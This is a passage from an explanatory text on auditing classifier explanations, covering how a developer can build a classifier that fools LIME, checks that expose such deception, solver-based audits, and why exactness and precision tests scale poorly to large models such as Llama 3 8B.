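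Being able to query the classifier helps, but its developer may deliberately design it to mislead the explainer. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier can discriminate on realistic inputs but behave harmlessly on the artificial ones that LIME generates. LIME's explanation then gives a harmless feature as the main reason for the decision. Measuring fidelity on the same artificial inputs doesn't expose the deception, because the surrogate may describe the classifier's behaviour there quite accurately.

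Shrotri and colleagues found that constraining the samples to inputs very close to real records often made the sensitive feature reappear as the main reason in explanations of a deceptive classifier. For an ordinary classifier, the main features changed little with distance from the records, so a large change can be a warning sign. They acknowledge that more sophisticated deception might get past this check.

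An auditor who has an encoding of the classifier can use a solver to check whether the classifier uses the protected feature. The search covers both realistic and artificial inputs, so it doesn't matter how the classifier tells them apart. But the auditor has to know that the encoding describes the classifier in use.

### Larger models

The exact comparisons all come from small models trained on tables with 9 to 21 features. Nobody has comparable error rates for large image networks or language models, and the percentages above cannot be used to estimate them.

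Checking whether a rule has any exceptions also becomes less useful as the number of features grows. A rule that fixes five of 50 yes/no features matches about 35 trillion inputs, so even with 99.9999% precision it would have about 35 million exceptions. For large models, nearly every short rule might fail the test that Ignatiev and colleagues used, including some that are almost always right.

Precision doesn't have this problem, because the number of samples needed to estimate it doesn't depend on the model's size. Choosing the inputs is harder. Narodytska and colleagues note that their method requires a formula for the valid inputs, which may not exist for images. Text raises the same difficulty. When Yu and colleagues explained Llama 3 8B's judgements of film reviews, the target precision of 0.95 applied to altered versions of each review, many of which nobody would write. Testing a rule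 on real reviews instead would be difficult, because the faster method's rules averaged 5.4 words and few real reviews would contain all the words in a rule.
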